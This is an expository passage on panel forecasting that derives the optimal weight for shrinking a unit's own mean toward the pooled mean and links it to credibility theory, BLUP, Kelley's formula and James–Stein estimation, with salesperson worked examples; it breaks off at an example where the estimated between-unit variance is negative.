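# Shrinking a unit's own average toward the pooled average in panel forecasting: the best weight and how to estimate it

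## The forecasting problem: many units with short histories

Panel forecasting is the prediction of the next value for each of many units, such as workers, firms or insurance policies, from past observations on all of them. A panel has N units with T observations on each, and in a short panel T is small, often between 2 and 10. Suppose a company has three months of records on each of several hundred salespeople. One of them, Ana, closed 12, 15 and 12 contracts, an average of 13, while the average over the whole sales force and all three months is 10. Her manager could forecast 13 for her fourth month, because that is her own average, or 10, because three months are very few for telling a good salesperson from a lucky one. The better choice depends on how much salespeople really differ and how much each person's results vary from month to month.

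The same problem comes up whenever there are many units with short histories. *Individual Shrinkage for Random Effects* (Giacomini, Lee and Sarpietro, 2026) lists studies of teachers' and physicians' effects, firms' discrimination in hiring, individual incomes, and banks' revenues after a regulatory change, when older data no longer help. *That BLUP is a Good Thing* (Robinson, 1991) gives insurance premiums and the breeding value of dairy bulls as further examples.

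### The model and its two variances

The simplest model that holds both considerations is

Y_it = A_i + U_it.

Y_it is the outcome of unit i in period t, here the number of contracts a salesperson closes in a month. The unit effect A_i is the unit's true long-run level, and the noise U_it is everything that makes one month differ from another for the same person. Across units, A_i has mean μ and variance λ² (the between-unit variance). The noise has mean 0 and variance σ² (the within-unit variance). The forecaster sees periods 1 to T and wants to predict Y_i,T+1.

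We assume that a unit's level stays the same in every period, including the one to forecast. We also assume that the noise in one month is uncorrelated with the noise in any other month and with the unit effect, and that σ² is the same for every unit. Giacomini and colleagues let both variances differ across units, but we start with common values. The calculations below use only means and variances, so they don't require a normal distribution.

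Since A_i and U_it are uncorrelated, the variance of a single observation splits into two parts:

Var(Y_it) = λ² + σ².

Let λ² = 2 and σ² = 3 for the sales force. Lasting differences between people then account for 2/5 = 0.4 of the total variance. This fraction is also the correlation between two different months of one salesperson, because the two months share only A_i. A person's history helps forecast their sales only because of this correlation. If λ² were 0, everyone would have the same level, and Ana's 13 would differ from it only by chance. If σ² were 0, her level could be read exactly from a single month.

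The manager cannot observe A_i, only the own mean, which is the average of one unit's past observations and equals A_i plus the average of T noise terms. The variance of that averaged noise is v = σ²/T, so with three months v = 3/3 = 1. Across the company, the salespeople's own means have variance λ² + v = 3, while their true levels have variance 2, so a third of the variance in own means is noise. In *Fixed Effects and Beyond*, a review of methods for estimating differences between units, Bonhomme and Denis (2025) treat it as a pressing practical question whether the dispersion of unit estimates reflects real differences or estimation error.

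### Own mean and pooled mean

The manager's two candidate forecasts are Ana's own mean, 13, and the pooled mean, 10, which is the average over all units and periods and estimates μ. The usual score for comparing them as general rules is the mean squared forecast error (MSFE), the expected value of (Y_i,T+1 − forecast)². Squaring counts a miss of four contracts sixteen times as heavily as a miss of one, and it treats forecasts that are too high or too low by the same amount equally. In *Panel Data Forecasting*, Pick and Timmermann (2024) call squared error the common assumption for a single unit, but point out that with a whole panel, one forecaster may care about the average over units and another about avoiding a very poor forecast for any of them. Squared error is attractive because its expected value can be written simply in terms of variances.

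A manager who knew Ana's A_i exactly would still miss by the coming month's noise, so no forecast in this model has an MSFE below σ² = 3. Forecasting rules differ only in their excess error, the MSFE minus σ².

For the own mean the forecast error is

Y_i,T+1 − (own mean) = U_i,T+1 − (average of U_i1, …, U_iT).

The unit effect cancels, so how much people differ does not affect the error. Two independent sources of noise remain, with variances σ² and v = σ²/T, so the MSFE is σ² + v and the excess error is v. In the example, the MSFE is 3 + 1 = 4.

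For the pooled mean, suppose first that N is large enough for it to equal μ. Then

Y_i,T+1 − μ = (A_i − μ) + U_i,T+1,

and the MSFE is λ² + σ². The excess error is λ², in the example 2, which gives an MSFE of 5. Here T plays no role: thirty years of records on everyone would not help, because the error comes from real differences between people and not from too little data. With a finite number of units the excess error is λ² + (v − λ²)/N. For 100 salespeople the MSFE becomes 4.99 instead of 5, slightly lower because Ana's own months are part of the pooled mean.

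The own mean has the smaller error when v < λ², and since v = σ²/T this is the same as

T > σ²/λ².

In the example the break-even point is 3/2, so the own mean is worse after one month and better from the second month on.

| Months of history (T) | Noise in the own mean (v) | MSFE, own mean | MSFE, pooled mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 5 |
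| 12 | 0.25 | 3.25 | 5 |

The row for T = 1 matches a lemma in Giacomini and colleagues, who take a unit's latest outcome as its own forecast and get 2σ² against λ² + σ². Break-even then falls where the two variances are equal. The threshold moves a good deal with the ratio. If salespeople differed much less, with λ² = 0.2, the manager would need more than fifteen months of records before the own mean became the better choice. (He need not choose, since a mix of the two forecasts can beat both.)

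The comparison also applies to forecasts with predictors. Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann (2024), in *Forecasting with panel data*, compare a separate regression for each unit with one regression for all units together. For large N, they find that the separate regressions have an excess error of h/T, where h measures the uncertainty in the estimated coefficients. The pooled regression has an excess error of Δ, which reflects differences in the coefficients across units and does not vanish as T grows. Without predictors, h is σ² and Δ is λ².

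Their two applications suggest that pooling forecasts better than separate regressions in some real panels and worse in others. For house prices in 362 US metropolitan areas, separate regressions had the highest MSFE of any method in more than half of the areas, and pooling cut the average MSFE by 8%. For 187 subcategories of US consumer price inflation, separate regressions did worst on 44% of the series, but the pooled regression did worst on 40% and best on 20%. The house price result reverses when the predictors are close to their sample average. This fits the theory, because a unit's own regression line is most reliable in the middle of its data, where h is smallest. In a model with no predictors, like the one for Ana, h always takes this smallest value.

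### Unit effects as random draws and as fixed numbers

So far A_i has been a random variable, as if each salesperson had been drawn from a large population. One could reasonably object that Ana is a particular person, and her long-run level is a fixed, unknown number.

*Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters* (2008) recounts an example from the statisticians Box and Tiao that shows when the random version is natural. If several groups of laboratory yields come from different batches made by one method, the batch means can reasonably be treated as draws from a common distribution. If the groups come from different methods, the means may lie anywhere in a wide range and have no strong relation to each other. Salespeople whom one company hired and trained seem more like the batches.

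The terms "fixed" and "random" are ambiguous. Gelman (2005), in *Analysis of variance*, lists five definitions in use and finds them incompatible. Under one, effects are random when the interest is in the population behind them, and under another, when the units studied are a small part of that population, so the same salespeople can be fixed by one definition and random by the other. Gelman imagines researchers who believe that five medical treatments are the only ones in existence, then learn that the five belong to a larger family. This discovery may change the label, but in Gelman's approach it does not change the estimates for the five treatments.

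It is more useful to redo the calculation with fixed numbers and see what changes. Write a_i for the fixed levels and ā for their average over the N units. The excess error of the own mean is still v, for every unit, since the level cancelled anyway. The excess error of the pooled mean for unit i is now

(a_i − ā)² + v/N,

a squared bias plus a small variance. Averaged over the units, the squared bias is the plain variance of the N actual levels, and this variance takes the place of λ². Kutta, Schumann and Dette (2025), in *Inference for Forecasting Accuracy*, find the same structure for regressions with fixed coefficients: an error of order 1/T for separate estimates, against a squared bias plus a variance of order 1/(NT) for the pooled one. They argue that assuming a distribution for the coefficients is unnecessary and may be restrictive, and on the question of which forecast is better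 on average their version indeed does without it.

The result for a single unit does change. Suppose Ana's true level is 12 and the average is 10. Ignoring the tiny v/N, the pooled mean has an excess error of 4 for her, and her own mean has an excess error of 1. For a colleague whose level is 10.5, the pooled mean's excess error is 0.25 and the own mean's is still 1. The random version gives the pooled mean an excess error of λ² = 2 for both of them, because it averages over all the levels either of them might have. If the levels follow a normal distribution with variance 2, about 52% of salespeople lie within one contract of the average, where the pooled mean has the smaller error. The pooled mean is therefore the better forecast for a slight majority of the staff, but it is worse on average because its errors are large for people far from the middle.

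For average loss, it makes almost no difference whether we treat the effects A_i as fixed or random. This follows from what Koenker and Gu (2024), in *Empirical Bayes for the Reluctant Frequentist*, present as the fundamental theorem of compound decisions. If a rule applies the same function to each unit's own data, its expected loss averaged over N units with fixed effects equals its expected loss on a single unit whose effect is drawn with equal probability from the N actual effects. We can therefore treat A_i as random without assuming anything about the process that produced the salespeople. Survey statisticians reason similarly when they estimate a figure for each of a fixed list of districts. *Pseudo-Bayesian unit level modeling for small area estimation under informative sampling* (2023) keeps random effects for such areas, even though the list already includes every area, because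 the assumed distribution prevents overfitting when data are scarce.

The theorem concerns the average over units, so it is little help to someone who cares only about Ana. It is also a formal identity that takes the list of effects as given, but a forecaster has to estimate their distribution. A further result is that rules built on an estimated distribution do well in mean squared error under both views, at least when the noise is normal. *Empirical partially Bayes multiple testing and compound χ² decisions* (2023) describes this result as deep and hard to prove.

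### Oracle and feasible quantities

The break-even rule compares T with σ²/λ². The manager knows T but not the two variances. Statisticians call a quantity an oracle quantity if computing it requires the true parameter values, and feasible if the data alone are enough. Ana's own mean and the pooled mean are both feasible, but the rule for choosing correctly between them is an oracle rule. Oracle quantities are still worth deriving. Koenker and Gu use the error of an oracle rule as the benchmark for feasible rules, since the difference is the extra error that comes from not knowing the parameters.

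Overstating λ² can reverse the manager's decision. Suppose he has only one month of data, knows from elsewhere that σ² = 3, and uses the variance of the salespeople's results, 5, as his estimate of λ². Because 5 is greater than 3, he concludes that differences between people outweigh the noise and forecasts that each person will repeat their last result, which gives an MSFE of 6. But the variance of 5 includes the noise. Subtracting 3 leaves the true λ² = 2, which is less than σ², and forecasting the pooled mean would have given an MSFE of 5.

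## The best weight when the variances are known

To mix the two forecasts, suppose the manager somehow knows the two variances, λ² = 2 and σ² = 3, and the average level of the whole sales force, μ = 10. He puts a weight w on Ana's own mean and the remaining weight on μ:

forecast = w × (own mean) + (1 − w) × μ.

A weight of 1 gives 13, a weight of 0 gives 10, and any weight in between moves her own mean part of the way toward the middle. Statisticians call this shrinkage. The weight with the smallest MSFE is the oracle weight, W, and it has a short formula:

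W = λ²/(λ² + v) = λ²/(λ² + σ²/T).

Three arguments lead to this formula. They assume different things, and the one that assumes the most also proves the most.

### Minimising the excess error

The forecast misses Ana's true level A_i by

w × (own mean − A_i) + (1 − w) × (μ − A_i).

The first bracket is her averaged noise, with variance v. The second is her distance from the average salesperson, with variance λ². Noise and level are uncorrelated, so the two variances add up, each multiplied by its squared weight:

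excess error = w²v + (1 − w)²λ².

Raising w adds noise but removes some of the error from treating Ana as average. The derivative with respect to w is 2wv − 2(1 − w)λ², which is zero at w = λ²/(λ² + v). The second derivative, 2(λ² + v), is positive, so this point is a minimum.

Putting W back into the excess error gives W²v + (1 − W)²λ² = Wv = (1 − W)λ². So the best mix has a smaller excess error than either the own mean (v) or μ (λ²), unless one of the two variances is zero.

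For Ana, v = 1 and W = 2/(2 + 1) = 2/3. The forecast is 2/3 × 13 + 1/3 × 10 = 12, and its excess error is 2/3, against 1 for the own mean and 2 for the pooled mean. Compared with the own mean, the forecast lowers the excess error by a third but the full MSFE by only about 8%, from 4 to 3.67, because next month's noise adds 3 to both MSFEs.

Pick and Timmermann derive the same weight from the errors of the two forecasts. The own mean's error has variance 4 and the pooled mean's error has variance 5. Their covariance is 3, because neither forecast can predict the coming month's noise. The standard formula for combining two unbiased forecasts gives the own mean a weight of (5 − 3)/(5 + 4 − 2 × 3) = 2/3. They then write the MSFE of the best mix as W times the MSFE of the own mean. This holds for the excess error but not for the whole MSFE, since 2/3 of 4 is 2.67 and no forecast can have an MSFE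 below 3.

The argument uses only means, variances and the absence of correlation, so levels and noise can have any distribution with finite variances. But it assumes that the rule mixes the unit's own mean and μ, with weights that add up to one.

### The slope of a regression

More generally, the forecast can be any straight line, a + b × (own mean). The best line comes from an ordinary regression of the next outcome on the own mean, so the best slope b is the covariance of the two divided by the variance of the own mean. Giacomini and colleagues derive the oracle weight this way, using a formula from Timmermann's *Forecast Combinations* (2006), a survey of methods for combining forecasts.

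The next outcome and the own mean share only A_i, so their covariance is λ². The variance of the own mean is λ² + v. The slope is the ratio of the two, λ²/(λ² + v), as before, and the line passes through the point where both variables equal μ. For the sales force, the covariance is 2, the variance is 3, and the intercept is 10 − 2/3 × 10 = 3.33, so Ana's forecast is 3.33 + 2/3 × 13 = 12. The weights on the own mean and μ add up to one without a constraint because the average outcome is the same in every month.

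In a scatter plot with each salesperson's three-month average on the horizontal axis and their fourth month on the vertical axis, the best line has a slope of 2/3. Forecasting each person's own average corresponds to a line with slope 1, and forecasting 10 for everyone corresponds to a flat line.

The slope is below 1 even though the own mean is an unbiased measure of a person's level. Brennan (2012), in *Regressed Score Estimates and Inconsistencies with Classical Test Theory*, explains why for examination scores. The regression of observed scores on true scores always has intercept 0 and slope 1, because a true score is defined as the average of observed scores over repeated testing. The regression of true scores on observed scores is a different line, and not the inverse of the first. Salespeople whose level is 12 will average 12 over many quarters, but those who averaged 13 last quarter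 include more people who had good luck than bad luck, so their levels average less than 13.

This argument relies on even fewer assumptions than the minimisation did. It uses the means, variances and covariance of two observable quantities, and we need the split into a level and noise only to calculate them. If the months were related in some other way, covariance over variance would still give the slope of the best line, but that slope would no longer equal λ²/(λ² + σ²/T).

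### The posterior mean under normality

A curve might forecast better than any straight line. To rule this out, we must also assume that the levels and the noise are both normally distributed.

Before seeing any of Ana's results, the manager's distribution for her level is normal with mean μ and variance λ². Given her level, her own mean is normal around it with variance v. Bayes' rule multiplies the two densities, and the exponent of the product is

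−(A_i − μ)²/(2λ²) − (own mean − A_i)²/(2v).

This is quadratic in A_i, so the distribution of her level given her record (the posterior distribution) is also normal. Completing the square gives its mean:

(μ/λ² + own mean/v) / (1/λ² + 1/v) = W × (own mean) + (1 − W) × μ.

The posterior mean averages μ and the unit's own mean, weighting each by its precision, which is one divided by its variance. For Ana, μ has precision 1/2 and her own mean has precision 1, so the posterior mean is (10 × 1/2 + 13 × 1)/1.5 = 12. The posterior variance is 1/1.5 = 2/3, which equals the excess error. The estimate of her level is therefore 12, with a standard deviation of about 0.8, and the forecast for her fourth month is also 12, with a standard deviation of about 1.9.

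The posterior mean has the smallest expected squared error of any function of the data, linear or nonlinear, and under normality it equals the mix with weight W.

Without normality, the mix is still the best linear forecast, but a nonlinear one can be more accurate. Suppose half the salespeople have a level of 8.6 and the other half 11.4. The variance of the levels is still 2, so W is still 2/3 and Ana's forecast is still 12, which is higher than anyone's true level. With normal noise, her posterior mean is 11.4. Averaged over the staff, the excess error is about 0.46 for the posterior mean and 0.67 for the best linear forecast. This distribution is rather extreme, and the gap is smaller when the levels are closer to normally distributed.

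### How the weight changes with T, λ² and σ²

Multiplying the top and bottom of the formula by T/λ² gives

W = T/(T + k), with k = σ²/λ².

When a unit's history is k periods long, its own mean and the pooled mean should get equal weight. In the example, k is 1.5 months.

| Months of history (T) | Oracle weight (W) | Forecast if the own mean is 13 | Excess error, best mix | Excess error, own mean |
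|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 11.2 | 1.20 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 11.7 | 0.86 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 12.0 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.80 | 12.4 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 12 | 0.89 | 12.7 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

The pooled mean has an excess error of 2 in every row. The weight rises quickly at first and then slowly. It reaches 0.9 after 9k periods, about 14 months, and 0.95 after 19k, about 29 months.

The excess error of the best mix, Wv, also equals σ²/(T + k), compared with σ²/T for the own mean. Knowing μ and the variances therefore reduces the excess error by exactly as much as k extra periods of data on each unit would. For this sales force k is a month and a half, which is a large gain with three months of history and a small one with five years.

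The weight depends on the variances only through their ratio, so counting contracts in dozens doesn't change the weight. If σ² doubles to 6, then k = 3 and Ana's forecast after three months drops to 11.5. If instead λ² doubles to 4, then k = 0.75, W = 0.8 and her forecast rises to 12.4. If salespeople differ very little, with λ² = 0.2, then k = 15, W is only 1/6 and her forecast is 10.5.

### The cost of a wrong weight

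Completing the square in w²v + (1 − w)²λ² gives

excess error = Wv + (w − W)²(λ² + v).

The first term is the smallest possible excess error. The second is the error added by using w instead of W, and because the distance between them is squared, small mistakes add very little. A manager who averages the two forecasts uses w = 1/2 and predicts 11.5 for Ana. His excess error is 0.75, only 0.083 more than the minimum of 0.667.

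The error curve is symmetric around W, so a weight beats the own mean (w = 1) if it is closer to W than 1 is. These are the weights between 2W − 1 and 1, or between 1/3 and 1 for the sales force. Likewise, any weight between 0 and 2W beats the pooled mean (w = 0). A forecaster who is unsure of W is therefore fairly safe with a moderate weight. For example, weighting the two means equally beats using either one alone whenever W is between 1/4 and 3/4, which here covers histories of one to four months.

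Dividing the increase in excess error from using w instead of W by Wv gives the relative increase, (w − W)²/(W(1 − W)). If a forecaster computes the weight from a ratio λ²/σ² that is wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the excess error rises by at most one eighth, whatever the true W is. The increase is at most a third for a factor of three and at most about 56% for a factor of four.

The manager's earlier mistake of using 5 for λ² after a single month led to an MSFE of 6. If he had put the same wrong number into the formula for W, he would have used a weight of 5/8 instead of 0.4, and the MSFE would have been 4.45. That is better than the 5 of the pooled mean and not far from the minimum of 4.2. Mixing would have avoided most of the loss, even though his estimate of λ² was two and a half times too large.

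The flat curve may also help explain why, as Timmermann reports, simple combinations that ignore the correlation between forecast errors often do better than refined schemes that try to estimate the theoretically best weights. Ignoring the correlation here means weighting the two forecasts by the inverse of their MSFEs, 4 and 5, which puts a weight of 5/9 on the own mean. The excess error is then 0.70 instead of 0.67. The best weight would reduce the error by only 0.03, and noise in estimating that weight can easily add more error than that.

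A fixed weight works well only when W is near the value it was chosen for, though. After twelve months W is 0.89, and the equal split has an excess error of 0.56, compared with 0.25 for the own mean and 0.22 for the best mix. The manager would then do much better to use the own mean alone than to keep the equal split.

### When the pooled mean is an estimate

So far we have assumed that the manager knows μ. Giacomini and colleagues also assume this in their theory, and note that applied researchers often subtract the mean from the outcomes beforehand. In practice, the forecaster uses the pooled mean instead of μ. The resulting loss of accuracy is easy to calculate when every unit has the same T.

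The forecast changes by (1 − W) × (pooled mean − μ). The variance of the pooled mean around μ is (λ² + v)/N, since it averages N own means that each have variance λ² + v. The error of the original forecast is uncorrelated with every unit's own mean. For Ana's own mean this is the basic property of a regression line, and for everyone else's it follows from independence between units. The extra error therefore simply adds (1 − W)²(λ² + v)/N, and because (1 − W)(λ² + v) = v, the total is

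excess error = v[W + (1 − W)/N].

With 100 salespeople this is 0.670 instead of 0.667. With ten it is 0.70, and with only two it is 0.83, still below the value of 1 for the own mean. With a single salesperson the formula gives v, because the pooled mean and the own mean are then the same.

The best weight does not change either. Measuring from the pooled mean multiplies both the covariance and the variance in the regression slope by 1 − 1/N, so the factor cancels. Estimating μ is therefore a minor problem in this setting, and estimating the variances is harder.

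### Insurance premiums

Insurers face the manager's problem when they set the premium for a policy with a short claims record. American actuaries used a "credibility formula", which sets the new rate to a weighted average of the old rate and the policy's own recent losses. The weight on the losses, called the credibility, grows with the volume of data. Actuaries had found that the formula worked well before anyone had a general proof of it.

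In 1967 the actuary Hans Bühlmann, in *Experience Rating and Credibility*, supplied a proof that assumes no particular distribution, either for the claims on one policy or for the differences between policies. He looked for the straight line in a policy's average claim over n years that comes closest to its true expected claim in mean squared error. The error splits into b² times the variance of the average claim around its expectation, plus (1 − b)² times the variance of the true expectations across policies. This is w²v + (1 − w)²λ² in other letters, and the minimum is at

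b = n/(n + k),

where k is the within-policy variance divided by the between-policy variance. With n = T this is the formula for W. One older convention gave a policy full credibility above a certain volume. In Bühlmann's formula b approaches 1 but never reaches it, because even a long record contains some noise.

Bühlmann's version is more general than the sales example. It allows the variance of claims to differ from policy to policy, and k then uses the average variance. The resulting b is the best common weight for all policies, though not necessarily the best for each one. Bühlmann also pointed out that claims in different years need not be independent. If they are dependent, some other function of n replaces σ²/n.

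He was not satisfied with squared error as the reason for using the posterior mean, and offered another, which he credited to Paul Thyrion. The premiums from all policies with the same observed record should equal the expected claims of that group. Only the posterior mean satisfies this for every possible record. For the sales force, it means that people with an own mean of 13 should, on average, sell what the manager predicts for them. Under normality their expected sales are 12, so the manager should forecast 12 rather than 13.

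### Goldberger's predictor

Econometricians call this weighted average the best linear unbiased predictor, or BLUP. Arthur Goldberger derived it in 1962 for regressions with correlated errors. Robinson describes Goldberger's predictor as the usual regression prediction plus a correction, which is the past residuals multiplied by the inverse of their covariance matrix and by their covariances with the future error.

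For Ana the regression prediction is μ = 10, and her three residuals are 2, 5 and 2. Each residual is A_i − μ plus that month's noise, so it has variance λ² + σ² = 5 and covariance λ² = 2 with each of the other two residuals and with next month's error. Solving for the weights gives λ²/(Tλ² + σ²) = 2/9 for every month. Pick and Timmermann's version for panels has the same factor. The residuals add up to 9, so the correction is 2 and the forecast is 12.

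Goldberger's derivation allows a separate weight for every month, so it justifies using a plain average of Ana's months, which the other derivations assumed. The plain average is best here because all months are equally informative about her level. Other patterns of correlation would give unequal weights.

The word "unbiased" in the name has caused confusion. Robinson explains that it means only that the average prediction equals the average of the quantity being predicted. Given a person's true level, the prediction is biased toward the pooled average.

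Schim van der Loeff and Leclercq (1975), in *A Note on Goldberger's Best Linear Unbiased Predictor*, show that at least two other principles lead to the same predictor. Robinson lists four derivations, two of which need normal distributions. This agreement is reassuring about the algebra, but it is not evidence for the assumptions that all the derivations share, including that the variances are known.

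### Reliability in mental testing

Psychologists had the formula forty years before Bühlmann. Kelley (1927), in *Interpretation of Educational Measurements*, estimates a pupil's true score as

r × (observed score) + (1 − r) × (group mean).

The weight r is the reliability coefficient, the correlation between pupils' scores on two similar forms of the same test. Kelley's example is a paragraph-reading test with r = 0.75 and a grade mean of 66. A pupil who scores 90 gets an estimated true score of 0.75 × 90 + 0.25 × 66 = 84.

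Two forms of a test share only the true score, just as two months of sales share only the salesperson's level. The correlation between the two forms is therefore the variance of true scores divided by the variance of observed scores, which is W. For the sales force, the correlation between the staff's averages in two different quarters is W = 2/3, and the correlation between single months is 0.4, which is W at T = 1.

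Kelley's formulas for the accuracy of the two estimates also match. The square of his standard error is v for the raw score and Wv for the shrunken score. In the example, the probable error, which is the margin that the error exceeds half the time, falls from 5.4 to 4.6 points. He noticed that the gain depends strongly on the test's reliability. At a reliability of 0.95 the adjustment hardly matters, but a shrunken score from a test with reliability 0.50 is as accurate as a raw score from a test with reliability 0.75, if observed scores are equally spread out on both.

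Brennan accepts that the shrunken forecast has a smaller error but thinks it has substantial drawbacks. It is biased, tending to be too low for people above the mean and too high for those below it. If Ana's true level is 12, her forecast will average 11.3 over many quarters. Across the sales force, the forecasts have a variance of 4/3, the true levels 2 and the own means 3, so the forecasts also understate how much people differ, while the own means overstate it.

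The bias does not count against the forecast if the aim is a small average error. Robinson gives an example with intelligence tests, where true scores have mean 100 and standard deviation 15. A result of 130 gives an estimate of 120.8 if the test's standard error is 10, and 127 if it is 5. Both estimates are biased for a person with a given true score but unbiased on average over all the people who might take the test. The manager observes Ana's record but not her level, so the relevant average is over the people who could have produced that record.

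Shrinking every salesperson's average toward the same pooled mean with the same weight doesn't change their ranking, as Brennan notes for test scores. The ranking can change if the weights differ or if each group is shrunk toward its own mean.

### The premises

The formula for W and the claim that it is the best weight rest on five premises.

1. The forecaster knows λ² and σ². In practice they have to come from the same short panel as everything else. Bühlmann wrote that nobody had yet attacked this problem for insurance data. The best-known solution, the James–Stein estimator, puts an estimate computed from all units in place of W.

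2. The variances are the same for every unit, and so is the length of the history. If they differ, a single weight can still be the best common weight, but a steady salesperson with a long record deserves a larger weight than an erratic newcomer.

3. The goal is a small squared error on average over all units, and the forecast is a straight line in the own mean. The average can hide large errors for people far from the middle. Only under normality is the best straight line also the best rule of any kind.

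4. The unit effects come from one distribution, so the pooled mean is a sensible target for everyone. Brennan points out that a pupil has as many different shrunken scores as there are groups to which the pupil belongs. Ana could be shrunk toward the average of the company, of her region or of people hired in the same year, and the formula gives no help in choosing.

5. Each unit's level stays constant, and its noise is independent from one period to the next and unrelated to the level. If Ana is improving, her latest month is more informative than her first, and a plain average of the three is no longer the right summary of her record.

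## Estimating one weight for all units from a short panel

To compute a feasible weight, a forecaster has to estimate λ² and σ² from the panel. Suppose a northern branch of the company has four salespeople and three months of contracts for each.

| Salesperson | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Own mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 15 | 9 | 12 | 12 |
| Carla | 7 | 13 | 10 | 10 |
| Dev | 8 | 5 | 11 | 8 |
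| Eva | 9 | 3 | 6 | 6 |

The pooled mean is 9. The branch manager wants one weight for all four people.

### From the panel to the weight

1. Estimate σ² from the spread of each person's months around their own mean. Ben's deviations are 3, −3 and 0, and their squares add up to 18. The other three people also have 18 each, so the total is 72. Divide by N(T − 1) = 8 and not by 12, because fitting four own means uses up four of the twelve observations. This gives σ̂² = 9.

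2. Divide by T to get the noise in the own mean: v̂ = 9/3 = 3.

3. Compute the variance of the own means. They lie 3, 1, −1 and −3 from the pooled mean, so the sum of squares, S, is 20. Dividing by N − 1 = 3 gives 6.67.

4. Subtract the noise: λ̂² = 6.67 − 3 = 3.67. If the result is negative, use 0 instead. Statisticians call this taking the positive part.

5. The feasible weight is 3.67/6.67 = 0.55.

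The forecasts are 10.65 for Ben, 9.55 for Carla, 8.45 for Dev and 7.35 for Eva. Steps 2 to 5 also fit into one line,

weight = 1 − (N − 1)v̂/S,

which here is 1 − 3 × 3/20.

Step 4 is needed because the variance of the own means is λ² + v. *Revisiting Empirical Bayes Methods and Applications to Special Types of Data* (2021) derives this from the law of total variance and also covers groups of different sizes. The ratio of 6.67 to 3 is the F statistic from the analysis of variance. The weight is 1 − 1/F, and the estimate of λ² is negative when F is below 1.

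Step 1 can also use the differences between neighbouring months. Two neighbouring months of one person share the same level, so their difference contains only noise and has variance 2σ². Half the average squared difference is therefore also an unbiased estimate of σ². Ben's differences are −6 and 3, with squares adding up to 45. The other three people have the same sum, so the estimate is 180/(2 × 8) = 11.25. It differs from the first estimate because only the difference estimate depends on the order of the months, and everyone in this branch happened to have a zigzag quarter. With normal noise and T = 3, its variance is 25% larger than that of the first estimate, but a slow change in someone's level inflates it less.

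Giacomini and colleagues' formula for the common weight uses successive differences and divides by N in step 3. On this panel it gives v̂ = 3.75, a variance of own means of 5, and a weight of only 0.25.

Such a gap between two reasonable recipes is mostly a symptom of having four units. Under normality the variance of λ̂² is

2(λ² + v)²/(N − 1) + 2v²/(N(T − 1)).

For the large sales force of the earlier sections, with λ² = 2, v = 1 and 100 people, the standard error is about 0.44. An estimate of λ² that is off by one standard error gives a weight between 0.61 and 0.71 instead of 0.67, which barely increases forecast error. With only four people from the same population, the standard error is 2.5, which is larger than λ². Nearly all of this error comes from the first term, so the number of units matters far more here than the number of months.

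### The constant N − 3 and the James–Stein theorem

The estimate of λ² in step 4 is unbiased before truncation, but the weight is not. The trouble is that S appears in a denominator. Under normality the average of 1/S is 1/((N − 3)(λ² + v)), so (N − 1)v/S is too large on average, by a factor of (N − 1)/(N − 3). Replacing N − 1 with N − 3 removes the bias:

weight = 1 − (N − 3)v̂/S.

This is the James–Stein weight for shrinkage to the grand mean, which is the pooled mean when every unit has the same T. *Shrinkage Estimators in Online Experiments* (2019) describes the shrinkage as roughly the ratio of noise variance to sample variance, multiplied by (K − 3)/(K − 1), where K is the number of units. In the northern branch the ratio is 3/6.67 = 0.45 and the factor is 1/3. The factor reduces the shrinkage from 0.45 to 0.15, which raises the weight from 0.55 to 0.85 and Ben's forecast from 10.65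 to 11.55. With 100 units the factor is 97/99, and a weight of 0.667 becomes 0.673.

In *Estimation with Quadratic Loss* (1961), James and Stein proved a result about this kind of rule that does not need the unit effects to be random. For shrinkage to the grand mean, suppose there are N ≥ 4 units with fixed true levels, and the own means are independent and normal around those levels with the same known variance v. Then, whatever the true levels are, the James–Stein rule has a smaller expected squared error, summed over all units, than the own means. It also has a smaller average MSFE.

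Their calculation also explains the number of units. Consider any weight of the form 1 − bv/S with a constant b. The total excess error over the N units is

v × {N − [2(N − 3)b − b²] × E},

where E is the expected value of 1/(N − 3 + 2K), and K is a Poisson variable whose mean is the sum of squared distances of the true levels from their average, divided by 2v. The own means have a total of Nv. Since E is positive, the rule beats them whenever the square bracket is positive, which means for any b between 0 and 2(N − 3). The best choice is b = N − 3, for every set of true levels. With three units no positive b works. (If the forecaster shrinks toward a point chosen in advance, three units are enough, because estimating the grand mean uses up one.)

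The moment recipe uses b = N − 1, which is inside the range only with six or more units. If negative weights are not truncated, it does exactly as well as the units' own means with five units and worse with four.

The size of the gain depends on how spread out the levels are. If the levels are draws from a normal distribution, the expected excess error per unit is

v[W + 3(1 − W)/N],

according to *James–Stein Estimation and Ridge Regression*, a textbook chapter. With known variances and an estimated μ, the earlier formula had (1 − W)/N in place of 3(1 − W)/N. Not knowing λ² therefore costs an extra 2(1 − W)v/N per unit, and *Small Area Shrinkage Estimation* (2012) arrives at the same term. For the sales force with W = 2/3 and v = 1, the excess error is 0.677 with 100 people, 0.77 with ten and 0.92 with four. The own mean has 1 in each case. If the levels are very far apart, W is close to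 1 and the guaranteed gain is close to nothing.

The theorem has several conditions and limits that matter for forecasting.

The theorem requires normal noise. James and Stein state, without proof, that some version of the result holds for any distribution with finite fourth moments, provided the constant in the numerator is small enough and the one added to the denominator is large enough. They wanted explicit formulas "one can seriously recommend" for such cases. According to the textbook chapter, the estimator often works perfectly well in less ideal situations, though the theorem doesn't cover them.

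The forecaster needs to know the variance v or have an independent estimate of it. When v is estimated, James and Stein divide the within-unit sum of squares by n + 2 instead of n, where n = N(T − 1) is its degrees of freedom. In the northern branch, this gives v̂ = 72/(3 × 10) = 2.4 and a weight of 0.88. The rule still beats the own means for every set of levels, but it keeps only n/(n + 2) of the gain it would have if v were known. That is 80% for this branch and 99% for 100 people with three months each.

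Finally, the guarantee applies to the total only, and the expected error for a particular person can go up.

### When the estimated variance between units is negative

Suppose a southern branch has the records (13, 7, 10), (6, 12, 9), (9, 6, 12) and (11, 5, 8). The months vary as much as in the northern branch, so v̂ is again 3. The pooled mean is also 9, but the units' own means are 10, 9, 9 and 8, so S = 2 and their variance is 0.67. Subtracting v̂ gives λ̂² = 0.67 − 3 = −2.33.

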